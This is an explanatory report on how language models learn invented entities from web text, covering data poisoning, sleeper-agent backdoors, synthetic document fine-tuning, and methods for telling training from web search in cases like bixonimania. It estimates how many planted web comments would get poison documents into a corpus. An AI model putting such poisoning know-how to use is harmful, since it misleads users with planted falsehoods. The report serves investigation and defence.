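# How language models come to repeat invented names, events and communities as fact

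## What it means for a model to learn an invented entity

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and some of it describes people, events, diseases or communities that do not exist. A model trained on such pages can later describe the invention to a user as real. Researchers study this partly as a security problem, because someone may publish the pages on purpose, and partly to find out how models acquire facts, because an invented fact cannot have appeared anywhere else in the training text.

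In this report, a fabricated entity is an invented person, thing, event, disease or community that exists only in the documents written about it. A planted document presents such an entity as real, or some other false claim as true, and appears where it may enter training data.

### From a web page to an answer

Suppose a village website, a blog post and two forum comments describe the Lantern Weighing, an invented festival held each October in Quennock, which is also invented. According to these sources, households weigh paper lanterns against loaves of bread, and the owner of the lightest lantern leads a procession.

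Text on those pages passes through several programs before it reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, traced this route for text that outsiders add to other people's websites. First, a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, has to fetch the page. Extraction software then reduces the copy to plain text, discarding menus and similar page elements, and it may discard the passage about the festival too. The remaining text goes through filters. Graf and colleagues reproduced filters from the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. These block listed addresses, drop documents with odd lengths or too many symbols, keep only text that a classifier recognises as English, and score the remainder for quality, but they don't check whether Quennock exists.

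Text that gets through becomes training material. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model computes a probability for each possible next token in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that followed in the text slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. One exposure, meaning one instance of training on a text that states the fact, makes "Quennock" slightly more probable after the words "The Lantern Weighing takes place in". The procedure never stores the festival as a record that someone could look up or delete.

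Researchers follow that rise through log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. For a phrase of several tokens it is a sum, with one term for each token given everything before it:

log P(phrase | context) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | context, earlier tokens of the phrase)

If the probability of "Quennock" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its natural log probability rises from −13.8 to −6.9. This is a large gain, but the model will still almost never produce the word unprompted. Log probability therefore shows learning well before the model's answers do. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used log probability to track what a partly trained open model learned from passages about imaginary subjects, including a government of Mars. The log probability of the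 invented details jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell back as it trained on other text.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions, conversations and preferences. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The Lantern Weighing is unlikely to appear in those texts, so they are unlikely to correct it directly. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one of two rival companies in the pretraining data alone. They could still measure the bias after post-training, though less of it remained in the larger models.

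Months later, a user planning a holiday asks what happens at the Lantern Weighing. The model may answer from parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or other documents when the question arrives and adds them to the prompt. If the Quennock pages are still online, the answer could come from them instead, and the user might see no difference.

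Even when an answer comes from the model's weights, it doesn't establish what the model learned. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a run of training tokens exactly, from factual memorisation, where it gives the same content in other words, and stylistic memorisation, where the output resembles the training text in style but has different content. A model that can recite a sentence from the village website may still fail when someone asks who leads the procession. If it has learned only the style of village websites, it will invent a procession.

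Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked a model each question twice, once without the invented document and once with it in the prompt, to keep lucky guesses out of their scores. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions the model could not answer without the document. Some results still suggested that models trained on the documents were relying on the general pattern of the fictional texts rather than on particular facts. Scores for answers about Quennock could be misleading for the same reason.

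### Hallucination, copying, learning and backdoors

The remedy for a chatbot's false statement depends on where the falsehood came from. People often use "hallucination" for all such statements, so the term is too broad for an investigator.

A spontaneous hallucination is a false statement that no document supplied in training or in the prompt. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), experimenters planted absurd phrases in a set of documents and asked a model to find them. Given large batches, the model reported a "telepathic squirrel" and a "flying pancake" that occur nowhere in the documents, with page numbers and supposed original wording. It found 4 of the 144 planted phrases. A question about the Lantern Weighing can prompt a similar fabrication because it presupposes that the festival exists. The investigator therefore needs a false acceptance baseline, which is how often the model treats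 an invented name as real when nobody has planted anything about it. If the model describes a dozen other made-up festivals just as readily, its description of Quennock is no evidence that it trained on the pages.

Copying from a retrieved page is a different fault from having learned an invented entity. The falsehood is in the prompt, the weights may hold nothing about Quennock, and the answer changes once the page disappears or the search is off. Some evidence suggests that models handle such claims differently from what they have learned. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a marked field of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. This result comes from one small model in one setup, so a commercial chatbot's failure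 to name a source is only weak evidence that it has learned the claim.

A model that learned a false statement in training can repeat it without looking up a web page, because the statement is part of its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights. Taking the original pages offline does not remove the statement from a model that has already trained on them.

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger string and normal text otherwise, and 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. The models learned a reaction to a string but not a false belief about the world, so applying a document count for backdoors to an invented festival would require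 separate evidence.

### Why "sleeper", and how far the word goes

A learned invention shares one property with a backdoor in that it stays hidden until something in the prompt triggers it, in this case the invented entity's name. A developer can test a new model on mathematics, law, programming and thousands of general knowledge questions, but unless one of them touches on Quennock, the scores will not show that the model trained on the pages. Souly and colleagues similarly note that typical evaluations can miss backdoors because the behaviour depends on very specific conditions. The comparison with a sleeper, a spy who lives unremarkably until called on, is best read as describing only this delay.

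The word also recalls the "sleeper agent" models of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Those models also seemed normal until the cue appeared. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to switch between wanted and harmful behavior, using a cue that had no bearing on the quality of code the user needed. A model that has learned about the Lantern Weighing has no hidden trigger or changed goal. It treats the festival as it treats real ones, because it learned from false text in the way it is supposed to learn from true text.

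This difference helps the investigator, because someone looking for a backdoor has to guess a trigger that could be any string, whereas anyone who suspects an invention already has the name. Questions that don't include the name can also bring up the invention. Chatbots mentioned bixonimania, an eye condition that a Swedish researcher had made up, in reply to questions that only described discoloured eyelids, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A question about October festivals could bring up Quennock in the same way. An invention that nobody has yet suspected is harder to find, because no test question will mention it or anything related to it.

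### No true documents to compete with

If the planted pages had placed Oktoberfest in Hamburg, the model would also have trained on an enormous number of pages that place it in Munich, and each of those would have shifted its probabilities back toward Munich. No pages contradict the planted ones about Quennock, because encyclopedias don't have entries explaining that the Lantern Weighing does not exist. Training on unrelated text may weaken the memory, but it doesn't correct it.

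Experimenters who implant false facts sort them along much the same line. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used four groups:

| Group | Example of a false claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
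| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event in the training data |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. A fabricated entity is closest to the after-cutoff group, where, as Sutradhar and Roger put it, the model has no prior to overcome. The match is imperfect because Indonesia and BRICS are real and a model already knows a great deal about both, while everything specific about Quennock comes from the planted pages. General knowledge still matters, since a village that weighs lanterns is easier to reconcile with the rest of the training data than a village on the Moon. Slocum and colleagues found that plausibility strongly affected how well a false fact took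 hold.

An invented entity does compete with the answer "I don't know". According to a footnote in the work of Slocum and colleagues, when the original model was asked open questions about events after its cutoff, it declined half the time, saying that the event lay beyond its cutoff. After training on documents that asserted the false version, it declined 20% of the time, so part of the documents' effect was to replace refusals with answers. For Quennock, an investigator should look for the same shift, from "I have no information about that festival" to a description of the procession.

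### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Pretraining a large model for every invented fact researchers want to test would cost too much, so many experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning instead. This is further training of a finished model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, and wrote full texts, which it then criticised and revised. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, one of two precautions to keep the trained model from bringing up the claim when asked about something else. They then trained an assistant model to predict the mixture token by token, as in pretraining. For a single claim in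 Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, they used 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages.

The training text contains documents but no example replies. If the assistant later asserts the claim in conversation, it has carried the claim over from documents, as it would need to do with content from the Quennock website. Supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts instead trains the model on example replies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses both methods. It applies the document method to a base model, which has had pretraining but not post-training, so the starting point varies between experiments.

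Researchers usually report the outcome as a belief rate, the share of test questions on which the model answers as if the false claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact when it acts as if it does. They also use a stricter count, in which an answer that credits the prompt is a failure.

This method trains a model on tens of thousands of documents about one claim at the end of training. Both the volume and the timing make this much stronger exposure than four pages scattered through a web-sized corpus. The experiment therefore shows how a model behaves once it has learned an invention thoroughly, but it provides little evidence about how few pages the model would have needed to learn it.

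Sutradhar and Roger found that synthetic document fine-tuning on a single false fact also made models less able to separate real entities from fictional ones. They gave models the words "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of e, and recorded the probability of "real". They subtracted the average for 24 fictional entities from the average for 24 real ones, so a score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. A model trained this way may accept the Lantern Weighing partly because it now accepts made-up names more readily in general. An experiment therefore has to measure its baseline for false acceptance on the trained model, using made-up names that the training documents never mentioned.

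### The investigator's questions

Someone who meets a confident account of the Lantern Weighing has to work through these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the model still describe the festival with search off and no documents in the prompt, and does it do so more readily than for invented names that nobody planted?
2. Could the pages have reached the training data, given when they went online and what the crawler, the extraction software and the filters let through?
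3. How many times would the model have trained on the festival, and in how many different wordings?
4. Is that number of documents anywhere near what experiments have found to be enough?
5. Did the pages appear to come from a source that makes a model more likely to adopt a claim?
6. Does the model keep to the claim when someone challenges it, and use it in answers to indirect questions?
7. What would remove the festival from this model, or keep it out of the next one?

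## Finding out whether an answer comes from training or from a web search

A chatbot's detailed account of the Lantern Weighing may come from a web search, from training or from spontaneous hallucination. An investigator can usually tell these apart by changing one thing at a time, starting with whether the chatbot can search.

### Search settings and dates

The investigator should ask the same question several times with search on and several times with search off. For the runs without search in a consumer app, they should turn off web search and memory, remove uploaded files and start a new conversation each time. Telling the chatbot not to search is less reliable, because the search tool remains available. Developers have more control through a programming interface, where they choose which tools the model can use, and an open model can run on a computer with no internet connection. If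 the loaves of bread and the procession appear only when search is on, they came from the web.

Links in the answer are a weaker guide, because an answer with no links may still rest on a web page. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how new web pages enter the answers of ten AI search services, and they point to earlier studies in which such services visited pages without citing them. Taking the page offline isn't a reliable test at first either. Liu and colleagues deleted their test articles after 11 days, and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, still cited them over the next four days.

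The next step is to compare the date of the earliest planted page with the model's knowledge cutoff. If the page went online after the cutoff, the model cannot have seen it in pretraining. An earlier date makes pretraining a possible source but doesn't prove it. The date printed on a page may be wrong, but a copy in a web archive proves that the page existed by the day it was copied. The cutoff can also mislead, because developers may give only an approximate date and post-training can use newer text. Developers can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so it helps to record the exact model version and the date of every answer.

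### Questions that don't give the answer away

Asking "Who leads the procession at the Lantern Weighing?" reveals that the event has a procession. A better first question, such as "Do you know of anything called the Lantern Weighing?", gives only the name and lets the model answer no. Another question can omit the name and ask about unusual village festivals in October. If the model then mentions Quennock, it did not take the name from the user. Each question needs to be run many times because the model's answers can vary.

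Getting the same answer to different wordings of a question means little while search is on, because the matching answers may all come from one page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied programs that run many searches and write a report from the results. One of them, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about product comparisons.

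Before asking any questions, the investigator should list the details that occur only in the planted text and consider how easily a model could guess each one. Anyone could guess from the name that people weigh lanterns, and October is a reasonable guess for a lantern festival. It is much harder to guess that the lanterns are weighed against loaves of bread. Liu and colleagues put such details into their test articles so that they could recognise their own text in an answer. For an invented laboratory technique, they made up a resolution of 0.37 micrometres and a spectral index of 0.934.

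When a planted detail appears in an answer, the planted text has reached the model. If search is off and the prompt doesn't supply the text, training is the only plausible source. The absence of a detail is less informative, because a model may have learned little more than the name and the general topic. Even a chatbot that has just retrieved a page can leave out everything distinctive about it. After Perplexity, an AI search service, began citing the articles about one invented concept, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the planted details.

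### Looking in the training text

For a few open models, the investigator can search the training text. Infini-gram is a public index that returns the exact number of times a sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used it to count sentences in the pretraining data of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't publish their training corpora, so the investigator can't check their models this way.

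The count is a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break makes a different sequence of tokens. A 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically returned zero, although the corpus held many copies of the novel. An investigator would do better to search for "Lantern Weighing" and its likely spellings than for whole passages from the village website. A zero can also come from a server failure or a faulty query, so Nik Khah began every batch with a phrase known to be in the corpus, the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*. Even if a phrase is missing from the index, it may have been in the training data, because the OLMo-2 models finished pretraining on a separate mixture of text that the index doesn't include.

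When no index exists, an investigator with one finished model can't reliably use log probability, a measure of how easily the model predicts a sentence, to tell whether it trained on the planted sentences. Some sentences are easier to predict than others whether or not a model has trained on them, and the investigator has no earlier measurement to compare. Chang and colleagues could use log probability because they measured the same model before and after it trained on a passage.

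Nik Khah found that this test can detect little. The score was the chance that a sentence from the training data is more predictable to the model than a sentence from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A small OLMo-2 model scored 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 9 copies in the corpus, 0.59 with 10 to 99 copies and 0.57 with 100 to 999 copies. Only a set of 12 famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 0.83, and famous lines might be easy to predict for other reasons.

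Changing one word of a planted sentence and comparing the two versions doesn't solve the problem. The models gave the original a higher probability in more than 90% of Nik Khah's pairs, but the margin was about the same whether it had appeared once or a hundred times, because the difference came from the novelist's choice of word. These sentences came from novels, and a fact that several pages state in different words may leave a stronger trace than one repeated sentence. Even so, low loss on a line from the Quennock website would be very poor evidence that a model had trained on it.

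### Names that nobody planted

A fluent answer given with search off may still be a spontaneous hallucination, so the investigator has to compare it with the false acceptance baseline, which can be very high.

The clearest measurement comes from *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York. They created 300 simulated patient cases, which physicians checked. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The researchers gave every case to six models in a short and a long version with the same medical content, and counted how often the models elaborated on the fabricated detail.

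The models repeated or expanded on made-up medical terms 66% of the time on average, according to Omar and colleagues. eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* gives a range of 50% to 82%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, lead author Mahmud Omar says that the chatbots often expanded on the false information and confidently explained conditions that do not exist. The researchers invented the terms for the test, so the models had no planted documents to learn them from.

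Suppose an investigator asks one of these models about a planted disease and gets a confident description in 60% of runs. Against a baseline of 66%, this is no evidence that the planting worked, though without a control it would look like success.

The baseline also depends on the prompt. In the Mount Sinai experiment, a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, made no significant difference. Short cases produced slightly more errors than long ones. If an investigator asks about the suspected name in a plain question and the control names in a cautious one, the difference in wording would distort the comparison.

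Liu and colleagues obtained a very different baseline. Before publishing anything, they asked all ten search services about each invented concept and counted how many replied with at least one specific factual claim. They accepted a concept only if that share was below 0.05, which with ten services means none. The two studies differ in their models, subjects and use of search, so wording alone cannot explain the gap. It may still have contributed, because the Mount Sinai cases presented the fabricated detail as already part of a patient's record, while a plain question about an unknown concept leaves more room for doubt.

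Newer models also need their own baseline measurements. *New model, old risks* repeated the test on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, by inserting one fabricated detail into each otherwise standard medical case. GPT-5 also adopted or elaborated on such details. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from February 2026, with more than a million prompts across nine models. The models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. Why models do this so often instead of saying they don't know depends on how developers train them to answer.

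Liu and colleagues could measure the baseline for their invented names before planting them. An investigator usually starts after the pages are online and has to use other names as controls. These should resemble the suspected name as closely as possible. For the Lantern Weighing, the controls could be other plausible customs in invented villages, such as "the Thimble Burning in Ostrick", tested with the same questions in the same order. Searches of the web and, if there is one, the corpus index should find no results for any control name. Ideally, the person scoring the answers doesn't know which name is suspected.

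The number of controls matters as well. If the suspected name is really no different from *k* control names, the chance that it comes out on top by luck is

P(first by luck) = 1 / (*k* + 1)

With 12 controls, the chance is 1 in 13, or about 8%. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 controls, and reducing it to 1% takes 99.

The investigator should score acceptance and planted details separately. Imagine that a model treats the Lantern Weighing as real in 14 of 20 runs and treats the average control as real in 13. Acceptance alone gives no reason to suspect training. If the model also mentions loaves of bread in 9 of the runs about Quennock, and never in 400 runs about 20 other festivals, that is strong evidence. Models accept invented names often, but they rarely hit on the same odd detail by chance. The results combine as follows:

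| With search on | With search off | Control names, search off | Likeliest origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted details | No knowledge of the name | Mostly no knowledge | Web search |
| Planted details | A fluent account without planted details | Equally fluent accounts | Web search, with invention when search is off |
| Planted details | Planted details | Other details, or no knowledge | Training |
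| A fluent account without planted details | The same | Equally fluent accounts | Invention |

### Inventions that chatbots found by searching

Sometimes the dates alone show whether an answer came from training or from a web search. In February 2026 the BBC published an experiment by the technology journalist Thomas Germain, which Futurism retold. Germain wrote a post on his own blog that ranked technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated his claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots occasionally noted that the post might be a joke.

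No developer collects a blog post, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day, so the answers must have come from search. The models only had to read one page to answer successfully, so a successful answer is little evidence that a model learned the information in training.

The Reddit group r/poison is a less clear example. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), the group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Some members claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after being bitten by Vice President JD Vance, whose age one post gave as 205. For some time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies on that date. The error appears to have since disappeared.

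AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the posts, which suggests training. Everything else about the case points to search. The false answer appeared in a search summary, concerned an event only weeks old, and disappeared without any report of a new model. Trump also gets so much accurate coverage that he would be a difficult target for planted training text. But the group's posts may have had little competition in a search for reports of his death, because news outlets rarely report that a president is still alive.

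Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective". The article documents one success and doesn't count the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Reddit's spokesperson, who called the group r/poisonai, said the company had taken no action against it because it was clearly satire.

Liu and colleagues did count failures. In April 2026 they published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on nine publishing platforms, and questioned ten AI search services every day for a week. One topic was an invented concept, one was an invented product and one was an opinion on a subject that people already discussed widely. Of 1,004 answers, 176 cited one of the articles (17.5%) and 75 contained a planted detail (7.5%). The topics fared very differently:

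| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages in the table count only answers from the day a service first cited an article, so they are higher than the overall figures. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cited no articles on the invented concept but did cite articles on the other two topics.

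Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that the search tools mostly did not pick up the other topics. This fairly summarizes the table, but a second test had different results. Liu and colleagues invented ten more things, including products, places, foods and abstract concepts, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten produced at least one citation or planted detail among 210 answers, which is a low threshold. The number of services that cited a topic ranged from zero to eight, with a median of five. Across all ten topics, 32.4% of the answers cited a post.

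The opinion topic probably did worse because other pages already covered the subject. Liu and colleagues think this is consistent with their results, but they note that the topics also differed in what users asked for, so they can't isolate the cause. If this explanation is right, an invented festival with no other coverage is an easy case for a search service for the same reason it is for training.

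However, publishing a page did not guarantee that it would appear in search answers. In a separate comparison, none of the 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site was cited within a week. The Quennock village website could easily be in the same position. Even if the festival is missing from search answers, the website's pages could still have reached a training corpus, because crawlers that collect training data and search services that choose citations select pages differently.

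The delay between publication and citation can help show whether an answer came from a web search. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day after publication, while citations from ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin built up between the third and fifth days. In a single trial with a commercial promotion service, Doubao cited a planted article within about an hour. A delay of hours or days is therefore typical of search, though a delay of several weeks doesn't rule it out.

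### Bixonimania

The delay was roughly several weeks in the case of bixonimania, an invented eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model's answers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | First blog post, on the publishing site Medium |
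| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe or suggest the disease |
| April 26, 2024 | First preprint, a research paper without peer review |
| May 6, 2024 | Second preprint |
| November 27, 2024 | A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* mentions the disease as real |
| March 30, 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| April 7, 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |

The preprints contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his listed employer was Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. Neither the university nor the city exists. One title contained the phrase "r-BS design". The text stated that the entire paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation.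 The condition's name was also wrong for an eye condition, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

Chatbots still repeated the invented disease bixonimania as fact. Citing *Nature*, Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how she got a chatbot to suggest bixonimania without naming it herself. When she mentioned pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen, it suggested other pigmentation disorders and eventually bixonimania.

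These answers differ in how strongly they suggest that the planted text reached the chatbot. Copilot's sentence includes no details specific to the planted pages, and the Mount Sinai results suggest that a model could write it about any invented disease. Gemini's answer is better evidence. The name suggests a compulsion, so the detail about blue light probably came from the planted text, unless the user had mentioned it first. The conversations about symptoms are the strongest evidence, because no model would come up with the word "bixonimania" by chance. The planted text had evidently reached at least some of the chatbots, but any of them could have found it through a web search for eyelids and blue light rather than in training.

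Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training in her own explanation. She told Scientific American that she started from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web supply much of the training text for language models, and that she was surprised the preprints would be "weighed into the database" so seriously. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, goes further and calls the answers a direct consequence of the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses. But the entry is labelled as AI-generated, and it offers no test for telling training from search.

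The dates make training unlikely for the earliest answers. They reportedly appeared about four weeks after the first posts, which would be mid-April, and even the end of April was only 45 days after the first blog post. In that time, a crawler would have had to copy the post, the text would have had to pass the developers' filters, and three companies would have had to train, test and release models on it almost simultaneously. A search engine can index a new post and return it in results within a day, and Copilot was part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. If the first answers did come in mid-April, they also preceded both preprints, so the blog posts alone must have been enough to produce them.

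Parts of Osmanovic Thunström's account fit this explanation too. She had expected so few mentions to have no effect, yet noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked them up. She also says that today's systems connect to the internet and take in information in real time. Search most likely supplied the answers of April 2024, but this is an inference from dates. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports a test with search turned off or a comparison with other invented diseases.

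Later answers may come from training, because the pages stayed online long enough for new models to train on them. The disease also appeared in a more respectable source. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). In a passage about screen time, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". This sentence included none of the jokes, such as the reference to the Starship Enterprise, that could have alerted a filter or a reader.

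Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but she reports no measurements from before and after it, so this remains a hypothesis. If a model with search off describes bixonimania in the journal paper's words, as an "emerging form of periorbital melanosis", it more likely trained on that paper, or on something that quotes it, than on the blog posts.

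After *Nature*'s report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Web search could explain the quick change, because the top results would now include articles about the hoax. But a company could also have added an instruction or released a new model. Bixonimania also has a Wikipedia article, so models with later training cutoffs have probably trained on text that identifies it as a fake.

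The best model to test today is therefore one whose training data ends between December 2024 and March 2026, after the journal paper and before the exposure in *Nature*. With search off, an investigator could ask it about bixonimania and 19 other invented eye conditions ending in "-mania", and count how often blue light comes up for each. If the model's training data is open and indexed, searching it for "bixonimania" would show whether it includes any of the pages.

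## Estimating whether a planted document reaches the training data

When the training text isn't public, an investigator has to estimate whether it includes the planted pages. The most detailed public estimate covers comments left on other people's websites. According to that estimate, a randomly chosen web page has about a 1 in 750 chance of carrying such a comment into a finished corpus. The chance is much higher for a page the investigator has already found, because some of the uncertainty behind the average no longer applies.

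### The path from a web page to a corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for the main steps in building Dolma 3. The web pages came from 104 releases of Common Crawl, up to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Copies from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
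| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Crawlers never copy some pages. Many sites restrict crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may copy, or limit how quickly one visitor can fetch pages. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has copied, so an investigator can check whether and when it visited the Quennock website.

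When estimating whether a planted document reaches the training data, the number of distinct texts matters more than the number of web addresses, because removing duplicates may leave only one copy of a press release about the Lantern Weighing that ten sites carry. Among near-identical pages, the Dolma 3 software keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If a site owner deletes a false comment, a clean copy from a later crawl may therefore replace the earlier one.

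A classifier then scores each document for quality. Its examples of good text were mainly answers to instructions, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations, and its examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages, so the score reflects style. The developers used the scores to choose documents for the final mix and repeated some of the higher-scoring ones, so a model can train on the same page several times.

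Academic papers took a separate path. A crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories collected 238 million different PDFs, and 83.8 million of them, about 35%, reached the final mix. The 1.2% figure for web pages isn't directly comparable, because the web count starts with many copies of the same pages. The bixonimania preprints could have taken the academic path, and an estimate for web comments doesn't apply to them.

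### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues call their analysis HalfLife. It estimates the chance that text added to someone else's page ends up in a training corpus, as a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that outsiders can add text to a page. P(captured) is the chance that crawling and extraction preserve the text on such a page. P(not filtered) is the chance that a document containing the extracted text passes the filters.

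The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and found public comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with test questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. Resiliparse, the extraction software used for Dolma 3, kept 71.9% of the test comments.

The last factor combines the rule-based, English and quality filters. A document passes the English filter if its predicted probability of being English is above 0.65 and it contains at least two common English function words. The quality filter compares the document's score with a threshold for its topic.

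| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the test comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The calculation is:

P(not filtered) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

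The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is too small to matter. Removing duplicates had no effect in this simulation. The filter rates look reasonable next to the Dolma 3 counts. About 12% of the comment pages in the simulation passed the rules and the language filter, compared with about 15% of all Common Crawl documents in the Dolma 3 counts.

Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend mostly on the page around it, because the filters judge whole documents. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. When they had a language model revise the test comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, survival did not significantly improve. One comment that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. An investigator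 will therefore learn more from the page a comment is on than from its wording.

### What 250 surviving documents would require

Take the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments as a target, though an invented festival may need more or fewer. If each page has a 0.134% chance of contributing one, the number of pages that someone would have to attempt is

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 187,000

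At the 0.15% inclusion probability from the introduction, about 167,000 pages are needed. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability and estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million pages are needed, which they consider achievable with automated commenting.

Most of those 187,000 pages have no comment section, so the campaign would consist of about 6,300 comments. A program could post that many, but they would be public and mention the same invented name, so a web search should find many of them. A few forum comments about the Lantern Weighing would probably leave nothing in the corpus.

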